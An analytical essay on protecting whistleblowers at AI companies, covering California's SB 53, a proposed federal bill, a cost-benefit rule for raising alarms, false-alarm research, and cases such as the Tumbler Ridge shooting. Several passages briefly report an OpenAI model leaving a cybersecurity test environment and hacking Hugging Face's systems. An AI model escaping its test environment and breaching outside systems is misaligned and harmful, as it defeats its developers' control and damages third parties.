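In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives, after a leave of absence. Landymore reports that she had opposed the company's decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI told her that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". According to The Currency, the company acknowledged her "valuable contributions" and said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

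Public evidence doesn't establish which account is right. Remaining colleagues who think the dismissal may have been a punishment have to consider that they could be punished too. The firing could therefore deter warnings even if the company had a good reason for it.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 after they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI-safety organization. The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The researchers warn that safety workers will now be afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers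 and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Similarly, a former xAI engineer who sued the company in June 2026 says it fired him for repeatedly warning about risks from its chatbot Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

### Would anyone act on a report?

People also hold back when they expect a report to achieve nothing. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite an AI Whistleblower Initiative survey of staff at leading AI companies. Every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The article doesn't give the sample size, which may have been small. People who answer a whistleblower group's survey may also be more worried than their colleagues.

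If the finding is even roughly right, protecting people's jobs solves only part of the problem. Suppose a law halves what employees would lose by speaking, but they also come to think a report is half as likely to achieve anything. The ratio of their loss to the expected benefit is unchanged, so in the volunteer's dilemma they are no more likely to speak.

A later survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) asks employees of six companies what stops them from speaking up and how their employers evaluate concerns. The answers could help distinguish fear of punishment from doubt that anyone would listen.

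### California's two routes

Many leading AI companies are in California, where the main protection used to be a general whistleblower law for employees. It forbids retaliation against someone who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, or to a person in the company with authority to deal with it. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that this law doesn't protect someone who reports a serious danger that breaks no law.

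Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, partly fills that gap. Its whistleblower rules apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they give insiders two routes for reporting.

Any employee can report that the company is breaking SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them from making misleading statements about catastrophic risks. An employee who sees the company ignoring its own framework can therefore report a violation of law, and general whistleblower law already protected such reports.

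The second route is for dangers that may be lawful, and it covers fewer people. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "covered employee" as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a mass-casualty weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

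A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The statute, as published by FindLaw, requires them to send monthly updates to the person who reported and to share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. A quarterly report to the board would bypass managers like those who stopped the Challenger warning, but it would arrive far too late to stop a launch planned for the next morning.

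If the company retaliates, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate reasons without the report. This would help the employee when the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal, but only if the law protected the original report. An objection to sexual content in a chatbot would probably not count as a warning of catastrophic risk.

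The state can also fine the company up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the penalty "meagre", but notes that the employee can also sue for damages. To someone who lost $2 million in shares, a lawsuit with an even chance of recovering everything is worth about $1 million before legal fees and years of waiting, so the law would still leave them with a large loss.

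SB 53 can protect a covered employee who raises an alarm before harm occurs, although the San Francisco Public Press describes it as offering no such protection. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a danger. But estimating the damage in advance is hard, and someone who expects 49 deaths falls below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. The anonymous channel is open to people who report in good faith, but if the company discovers who they are, they can sue for retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief.

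### The employee who saw it coming

While OpenAI was testing a model's cybersecurity skills in 2026, the model left the test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had foreseen this, warned a government office a month earlier, and then been fired.

California's general law would help only if the engineer could also point to a suspected legal violation, and at that point the model hadn't yet entered anyone's systems. Under SB 53, an engineer working on safety would probably be a covered employee, and a model evading its developer's control is one of the dangers the law lists. The main difficulty is the size of the harm. A model that gets into another company's servers doesn't necessarily kill anyone or do a billion dollars in damage, so the engineer would need some reason to think it could do something far worse than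 a break-in. If the test broke a promise in OpenAI's published framework, reporting that would be much safer, because the engineer wouldn't have to estimate deaths.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would suit this engineer better. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have had a similar standard for decades, and that courts haven't interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress.

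But the bill adds a condition that the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that this makes the whistleblower prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and gives the employer a defense. If OpenAI had added one extra monitor after the engineer complained, its lawyers could call that an appropriate response. The bill offers double back pay but doesn't mention shares explicitly or protect a worker's immigration status, so it would leave out two of the largest losses some AI staff could face.

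In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. As of August 20, 2026, neither the amendment nor the earlier bill had become law. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027.

New York's whistleblower law already uses a "substantial and specific danger" test, and significant harm to even one person can be enough to meet it. The law also covers contractors. It would probably protect the engineer's warning if the job were in New York, while a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco might have no protection. Other states' laws vary, but most protect only people who report violations of law.

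The European Union's AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch think American insiders may use it if no US agency has the expertise to understand them. The EU's whistleblower directive protects relatives as well as the person who reports, which matters in families where both partners work in AI. But if the engineer warned the AI Office, they could still have trouble using European law to get back a job in San Francisco. The EU's AI Act also generally doesn't cover testing before a product reaches the market, so the danger might fall outside the AI Office's remit.

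| Rule | Status | Safety engineer at OpenAI in California | Employee of an outside testing organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | In force | Protected if the warning disclosed a suspected violation of law | Not protected against OpenAI |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | In force | Protected only with reasonable cause to expect harm above the threshold | Not protected |
| SB 53, violation of its rules | In force | Protected | Not protected |
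| Federal bill and amendment | Not law as of August 2026 | Probably protected, unless OpenAI had responded "appropriately" | Probably not protected under the bill |
| New York's law | In force | Not protected unless the job is in New York | Uncertain |
| EU channel | Open | Can report, but with doubtful job protection | Can report; protection depends on where they work |

The last column shows a serious gap, because an outside tester who owns no shares in the company may judge a log more impartially than the company's staff. Ganz and Koch point out that a confidentiality agreement could stop the tester from warning even the company's board. Psst's online safe or a private list of signatories might help the tester find other worried people, but neither would cancel the agreement.

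None of the American rules above protects an insider who gives a story to a newspaper. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI-safety groups either, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. So the three researchers OpenAI fired probably had no whistleblower protection, even if everything they shared was true. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to cover public disclosure when other channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent, much as the Right to Warn letter did.

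### The employers' case for limits

An early draft of SB 53 also protected contractors, board members and company officers. Legislators narrowed the bill in September 2025 to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it.

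Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people have these protections, more might use them unfairly. Companies worried about losing trade secrets and being "dragged in public". The unilateralist's curse gives some support to the argument against protecting too many people. In the example of the harmless log, letting only four of the ten employees report would cut the risk of a false alarm from 65 to 34 percent. Safety staff may also make fewer mistakes than people who know less about the system.

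A company can have a good safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to forbid staff to share secrets, even with a well-meaning outside group. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in the OpenAI investigation concerned the design of the company's infrastructure. Such details might help someone steal a model.

These arguments are much weaker against reports to the attorney general. SB 53 keeps those reports out of public records, and the attorney general must consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. A contractor who reported there wouldn't be giving the design to a competitor. Limiting where people can take secrets addresses the problem more directly than excluding contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry and do much of the testing.

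In 2020 California passed a law letting employees who win retaliation cases recover their legal fees. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) notes that critics thought this would encourage people to sue instead of settling disputes, but legislators weren't convinced. The law mainly helps people with a reasonable chance of winning, since those who lose still have to pay their own lawyers.

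### Do protection and rewards bring in better reports?

The earlier table for four people gives a rough answer. If protection lowers the estimate each person needs before speaking from 2.0 to 1.0, the group misses far fewer good alarms and raises only a few more harmful ones. That is an improvement if the two mistakes are equally common and equally bad.

Lowering the bar from 1.0 to zero is a much worse trade, because it adds few good alarms and the group then raises harmful ones half the time. A reward could push the bar below zero by giving people a reason to report even when they thought it would do slight harm. At −0.5, the group raises harmful alarms 77 percent of the time. So protection probably does the most good for people with the most to lose, such as an engineer who could lose a visa and $2 million in shares.

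Evidence from finance and health care is more encouraging about rewards. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees brought to light 41 percent of the fraud cases at large American health care companies, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care employees can often collect a share of the money the government recovers. But health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap, and a study of frauds that came to light can't show how many honest companies were mistakenly accused.

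The SEC also pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties. It received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Officials can set such tips aside without telling anyone, so the main loss is the time they spend on them.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud against shareholders, but it didn't reward them. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary, according to Gitau and colleagues. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries in 2010. The earlier dismissals show that people can take a risk because they think a law protects them and then discover that it doesn't, even if their reports are accurate. Contractors and outside testers at AI companies could also find that they aren't covered.

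Rewards would be harder to arrange for AI. The SEC can share a penalty with the person who reported the fraud, but there may be no penalty to share when a dangerous test breaks no law. The proposed federal act would compensate insiders for retaliation but would not pay a bounty for a correct warning. A bounty for the first accurate report would encourage each of the ten employees to report without waiting for the others, but it would also encourage them to report before spending an afternoon checking the log against the network records.

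## What a mistaken alarm costs compared with a late one

Protecting insiders leads to more false alarms as well as more true ones. Whether protection is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistaken alarm does compared with a late one, and on whether anyone can repair that harm. An employee deciding what to do about a strange log has to weigh the same things.

### A rule for deciding

Let p be the employee's probability that the danger is real, after allowing for what colleagues' silence suggests. L is the loss an alarm would prevent if the danger is real, H is the harm the alarm would do if it isn't, and K is the private cost of speaking. The employee should raise the alarm when

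p × L > (1 − p) × H + K

Collecting the terms in p gives the lowest probability at which speaking is worthwhile:

p > (H + K)/(L + H)

All four numbers depend on who receives the alarm. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system escaped, and assigns a loss of 100 to an escape that nobody deals with.

| | Safety team | Press |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented if the danger is real (L) | 80 | 90 |
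| Harm if it isn't (H) | 1 | 60 |
| Private cost (K) | 1 | 10 |
| Expected benefit, p × L | 16 | 18 |
| Expected cost, (1 − p) × H + K | 1.8 | 58 |
| Lowest p that justifies speaking | 2.5% | 47% |

The employee should tell the safety team and not the press. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two audiences is large enough that this conclusion would hold even if they were considerably off. Telling the press would pass the test at 20 percent only if the harm of a false story were below 10 instead of 60.

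If the safety team dismisses the report without checking it, p is still 20 percent, because the dismissal isn't evidence of an escape. The employee should therefore try the board or a regulator before a newspaper. If the team confirms the escape and managers ship the system anyway, p might be 95 percent. Going to the press then has an expected benefit of 85.5 and an expected cost of 13. The employee should still ask whether the board could achieve as much with less damage.

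L covers only what this alarm would prevent. If a colleague is 95 percent likely to make the same report tomorrow, L and H both shrink to a twentieth, but K stays the same. Even the report to the safety team then fails the test, with a benefit of 0.8 against a cost of 1.04. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, because if the colleague makes the same calculation, neither of them reports.

### Six audiences

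The table below gives rough judgments about each audience an employee could take the log to. The delays are guesses at how long each audience would take to act.

| Audience | Can anyone undo a mistaken report? | How well will they check it? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Yes, in one conversation | Quickly, but they may share the mistake | Hours |
| Manager or safety team | Yes, for some wasted work | Well, if they want to know | Days |
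| Board | Mostly, though a paused launch costs money | It can order an inquiry but depends on staff for expertise | Weeks |
| Regulator | Partly, since a formal inquiry is slow to close | Independently, if it has the expertise | Weeks or months |
| Press | Hardly, since many readers miss a correction | Reporters can call other sources but rarely see the system | Days or weeks |
| Public, through a post online | No | Nobody checks before it spreads | None |

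Reports get harder to take back as the employee moves down the list, but the checking doesn't always get worse. A regulator may check more honestly than a manager who wants the launch to go ahead. Reports to a regulator are also among those that whistleblower law is most likely to cover.

If an escaped system might do its damage tonight, the employee should phone whoever can shut it down. A public post takes only a minute, but its readers can't switch the system off.

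The order also matters because an employee can go to a newspaper after telling the board, but can't make the matter private again after telling a newspaper. An employee in a hurry could tell the board and a regulator on the same day and still keep most of the advantage of starting privately.

### Why checking weakens the curse

A private report is less exposed to the unilateralist's curse than publication is, because the final decision passes from the most alarmed employee to the safety team, which has better evidence.

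If the ten employees report a harmless log to a team that catches nine out of ten mistakes, the risk of a false alarm getting through falls from 65 percent to 6.5 percent.

The team may also dismiss one real danger in ten. Letting employees appeal to an equally accurate board that does its own checking cuts that to one in a hundred. It also gives false alarms a second chance to be accepted, which raises the 6.5 percent to about 12. That seems a good trade when the danger is serious, but a board that only asks the safety team what it thinks adds very little.

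Journalists check stories too, but giving the information to several of them can recreate the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that one outlet is enough to release a story, so the more journalists have the information, the more likely it is to come out. If each of five reporters has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly believing the employee, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will.

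Reversible mistakes still do some damage. Bostrom and colleagues note that people waste resources undoing them, may not notice the harm until it has happened, and can end up reversing each other's decisions repeatedly. For example, one employee might persuade a manager to pause a test, and another might persuade the manager to restart it.

### Warnings and instructions

Warning that a danger exists is usually much easier to justify than publishing the details that would let someone cause it, because the details can do harm even when the warning is accurate.

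In 1979 The Progressive, a small American political magazine, published an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Bostrom and colleagues write that probably only four governments had known this before, and each had kept it secret. The magazine's staff accepted that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb. They thought the risk was justified because secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny.

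Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources, visits and interviews. When the editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy, the government sued, and a judge blocked the article for about six months. The judge feared that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". If he was wrong to block the article, it could still appear later, but nobody could withdraw the design once it was published.

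The lawsuit also revealed information. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that officials had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was substantially right. Then, despite court orders against two other publications, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from a hobbyist who had worked out his own design, and the government dropped the case.

Even Daniel Ellsberg told Morland that nuclear weapon designs should stay secret. Ellsberg's own leak, the Pentagon Papers, revealed to Americans what their government had done, whereas Morland's article also gave other governments information about weapon design. The magazine could have made much of its argument about secrecy without the design, though its editors might have replied that only publication could prove how easily the secret could be uncovered. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the editors were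 wrong.

In 2022 Urbina and co-authors reported that an AI model built to design drugs had also proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, they published the result as a warning, withheld operational detail and never made any of the molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs.

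They also chose their audiences in a sensible order. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* recounts that one of the team presented the work at a 2021 conference on chemical and biological arms control, before it appeared in a journal. They later briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. A co-author, Filippa Lentzos, hoped the research would be a "useful springboard" for policy.

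Withholding details gave only partial protection, because any warning had to disclose the main finding, which was how easily someone could misuse such a model. The horsepox researchers faced a similar difficulty.

An AI insider can usually leave the method out of a warning more easily. But outsiders can't check a warning without details, so they have to take the insider's word for it. One answer is for the insider to give the full log to a regulator or board member who can keep it confidential and announce whether the danger is real.

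### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A false alarm may also make people ignore the next one. In Carnation, Washington, an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that she no longer trusted it and would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

Researchers have studied the effects of false alarms most closely with American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80 percent of warnings were false around the time of the deadly 2011 season. The forecaster James Spann had "no doubt" that this killed people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing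 more storms, giving shorter notice*.

Surveys of residents have produced conflicting results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done during a recent warning. When a county's false-alarm share was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident took protective action were about 18 percent lower. Yet residents didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65 percent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, though in most areas more than half the warnings were false. It is hard to see how people could lose faith in warnings because of false alarms they hadn't noticed, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

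*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between the actual share of warnings in a county that were false alarms and whether residents took action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. Perhaps people who often take shelter remember more false alarms. After a false alarm, 58 percent said they would be more likely to heed future warnings, and 38 percent said they would second-guess them.

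Places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways that surveys miss, so an experiment is useful. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, had people in Britain play ten rounds in which they could pay for protection against extreme weather. They randomly gave some players forecasts that produced false alarms in nearly half of the first nine rounds, compared with 13 percent for players with accurate forecasts. The false alarms made players less willing to pay after a warning, but this effect was small compared with that of the probability stated in the forecast.

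An insider can use that finding by stating a probability. If the log turns out to be faulty, an employee who reported a one-in-five chance of an escape loses less credibility than one who reported an escape as fact. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) similarly advises that openness from warning agencies can limit skepticism and build trust.

Tornado warnings are an imperfect guide to AI companies, because the same agency warns the same people repeatedly, while a board may hear only a few alarms, each from a different person. Still, the employee can count lost trust as part of H. If a false report would make the safety team five percentage points less likely to heed the next real one, and heeding that one would prevent a loss of 80, then H rises by 4. The lowest probability that justifies telling the team goes up from 2.5 to about 7 percent, well below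 the employee's probability of 20 percent.

### Waiting can be irreversible too

An employee who stays silent until the harm has happened can no longer prevent it by speaking. Silence can still feel like the choice that keeps every option open, because someone who says nothing today can speak tomorrow.

Suppose a real escape has a 5 percent chance each week of doing its damage. With p at 20 percent, waiting a week before telling the safety team reduces the report's expected benefit by 0.2 × 0.05 × 80, or 0.8. Waiting a year reduces it by about 15, nearly everything the report could have achieved. A week's delay is a small loss if checking might prevent a mistaken newspaper story with an H of 60. But it makes little sense to spend a week checking before telling the safety team, which would do the checking anyway.

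*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applied similar reasoning to volcanoes. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, the study assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a $20 million catastrophe. A missed eruption then costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. For Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the study estimated that acting on forecasts would have cut losses by about 90 percent, despite 40 false alarms.

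These estimates assume that people keep obeying alarms, which is doubtful after thirty of them. Ardid and colleagues reply that people still evacuate for tsunami warnings, which also have a high false-alarm rate. A harder problem for an AI insider is that the employee's 20 percent is largely a guess, whereas the volcano researchers could test their forecasts against years of seismic records.

False alarms and missed eruptions often hurt different people. At Whakaari, closures cost tour operators money, while a missed eruption endangers visitors and guides. Managers at an AI company are in a similar position to the tour operators. If pausing a launch costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 80, a pause is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 6 percent. A manager who counts only a tenth of the public's loss would pause only above 38 percent, and would let the system ship on the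 evidence in the log.

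## Recent warnings from inside AI companies

Four warnings from inside AI companies became public between 2024 and the end of 2026. An OpenAI researcher sent the board a memo about weak security and later lost his job. OpenAI staff reviewed the account of a ChatGPT user who went on to kill eight people, and the company didn't tell the police. More than 1,100 employees of rival companies signed a letter about the pace of AI development. More than two dozen people told a reporter about fears over unreleased models. The table briefly answers the same five questions about each case.

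| | Security memo | Tumbler Ridge | Joint letter | Axios report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people knew? | A few had read the memo | A review team and whoever made the decision | At least 1,200 shared the worry | More than two dozen spoke |
| Was their evidence independent? | Partly, since a security incident supported the memo | No, they were judging the same account | Partly, since they worked at rival companies | Partly, for the same reason |
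| Who bore the cost of speaking? | The author, though OpenAI disputes the reason | Nobody went to the police, so nobody bore it | Few people, since two of the companies endorsed the letter | The sources, if their employers identify them |
| Could anyone undo the step? | Yes, the board could ignore the memo | A mistaken police visit, partly; the deaths, never | Yes, it committed nobody to slow down | The story, no; a delayed release, yes |
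| Was someone else likely to act? | Possibly, since leaders had read the memo | Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have had the chats | The letter needed many signers | Company leaders had already given the general warning |
| Closest fit | None: he spoke, and the board listened | Overruled or misjudged, depending on whose account is right | None: people acted together | Unclear |

### A memo to OpenAI's board

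Leopold Aschenbrenner told his side in a podcast interview in June 2024, the same week the Right to Warn letter appeared. By his account, summarized in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or main research secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident at OpenAI a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board pressed management about security. Management was unhappy with him, and HR gave him a formal warning.

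OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information that the company accused him and another researcher of leaking. According to NDTV, Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a brainstorming document about future safety measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. He says he had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, which he says was already public. He also says the company told him it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

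OpenAI denies this. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Both sides give the outside document as a reason for the dismissal, but they disagree about whether the memo was another.

The order of events is also unclear. Fortune (2024) links the memo to a breach in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the FBI or the public. CryptoSlate reports that Bourgeois said the company had dealt with that breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner was hired. Either the incident a few weeks after his memo was a different one, or someone has the order wrong.

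This doesn't look much like a volunteer's dilemma, since Aschenbrenner acted, though the leaders who found the memo helpful could have passed it to the board themselves. They may have been waiting for someone else to do it, or may have thought that managers could handle the matter. The memo doesn't fit the unilateralist's curse well either, because it went to people who could check it and reject it, so even a badly mistaken memo would have done the company little harm. Sending a document to three outsiders is harder to undo, and whether that was a misjudgment depends on what the document contained.

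If Aschenbrenner's account is right, his case is discouraging for anyone who plans to tell the safest audience first. In the earlier example of the log, an employee needed to be only 2.5 percent sure of the danger to justify telling the safety team. If telling the team had been as bad for the employee as going to the press, the employee would have needed to be about 14 percent sure.

Two months after his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published an essay on the future of AI that went viral, and he later started a hedge fund based on its argument (Fortune, 2025). But few dismissed employees become famous, so colleagues deciding whether to write a similar memo can't count on a similar recovery. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a commentary on the interview, notes that he said he could have been more diplomatic. A colleague could conclude from his case that a gentler memo would be safe, or that any memo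 to the board is dangerous.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at a local school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's automated system flags the account, staff review it, and the company bans it without telling the police |
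| After the ban | Van Rootselaar uses a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting |
| February 10, 2026 | The shooting |
| February 24–26 | Canadian ministers question OpenAI in Ottawa, and the company promises changes |
| April | Families of seven victims sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| September 2 | People who were at the school file 30 more complaints |
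| September 18 | OpenAI asks the court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits |
| September 21 | British Columbia sues OpenAI |

The two sides disagree about who decided not to call the police, and why. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September complaints add that the investigators were overruled by the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane. One complaint says that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. It says this "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but don't know it firsthand. British Columbia's lawsuit also says, based on whistleblowers and Wall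 Street Journal reporting, that safety staff recommended calling the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him, and that politics and public relations play no part in such cases. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators recommended calling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a February letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

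If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators were in much the same position as the Challenger engineers, whose warning was overruled by managers. If OpenAI is right, the people responsible honestly applied a rule that led to a terrible decision. That would be the opposite kind of misjudgment to the unilateralist's curse, and closer to the spoiler case if the report needed several people's approval.

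After the decision, any investigator who disagreed could still have phoned the police alone, and several may have held back in the hope that a colleague would. The lawsuits, as Bond describes them, concern what the team recommended, not what its members considered doing afterward. An investigator who phoned the police would have risked their job with little legal protection. Even California's SB 53, which became law three months later, would probably not have covered the danger as a catastrophic risk, because the shooting killed eight victims and injured about two dozen people, fewer than the law's threshold.

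An investigator would not have learned much from colleagues' agreement, because they were all judging the same account. The police might have had independent evidence, such as earlier complaints or a record of guns in the house. That is a reason to set a lower bar for telling the police than for acting on the chats directly.

### The privacy case against reporting

Every report to the police also exposes a private conversation, and most people who write about violence never commit any. O'Leary's letter says the company has to protect the privacy of the "vast majority" of its hundreds of millions of users. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that Canada should ask AI companies to be more open about their safety policies rather than to make more reports to the police. OpenAI's standard at the time required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm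 to others".

An example with invented numbers shows why the number of users matters. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning an attack. An automated system flags 90 percent of the planners and one innocent user in 10,000. It therefore flags 450 planners and about 50,000 innocent people. If the company reported every flagged user to the police, it would report more than 100 innocent people for each planner.

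Trained reviewers could read all the flagged chats first. If they passed on 90 percent of the real cases and cleared 99 percent of the innocent people, the police would receive reports on 405 planners and about 500 innocent people, so about 45 percent of the reports would be right. The privacy argument is therefore strong if companies report every flag, but much weaker if they report only the cases reviewers recommend. This is partly why it matters whether OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police in June 2025.

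Banning an account without reporting it can also leave everyone worse informed. After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account, which it knew was alarming, she carried on with another that it didn't connect to her.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had already made its referral rules more flexible. Under the new rules, the company can report a user who hasn't named a target, a method and a time. Experts in mental health and behavior now help assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

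The letter says OpenAI brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI loosened its rules before February 2026, it might have caught the account by rechecking old cases. The minister, Evan Solomon, later said OpenAI would recheck old cases and send any that met the new standard to the police. An OpenAI spokesperson described other steps to BetaKit but didn't specifically confirm the review.

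Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police. In September, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had caused the new lawsuits by walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Two weeks later, the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia is seeking money and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence.

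The new rules still leave the decision with the company. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, describes a gap in what Canada requires of AI companies when their systems detect alarming behavior. It reports that Solomon and Altman discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Tim Marple, formerly on OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that only companies that profit from the technology examine the safety systems.

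### Twelve hundred signatures

On July 28, 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI progress.

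The signers aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

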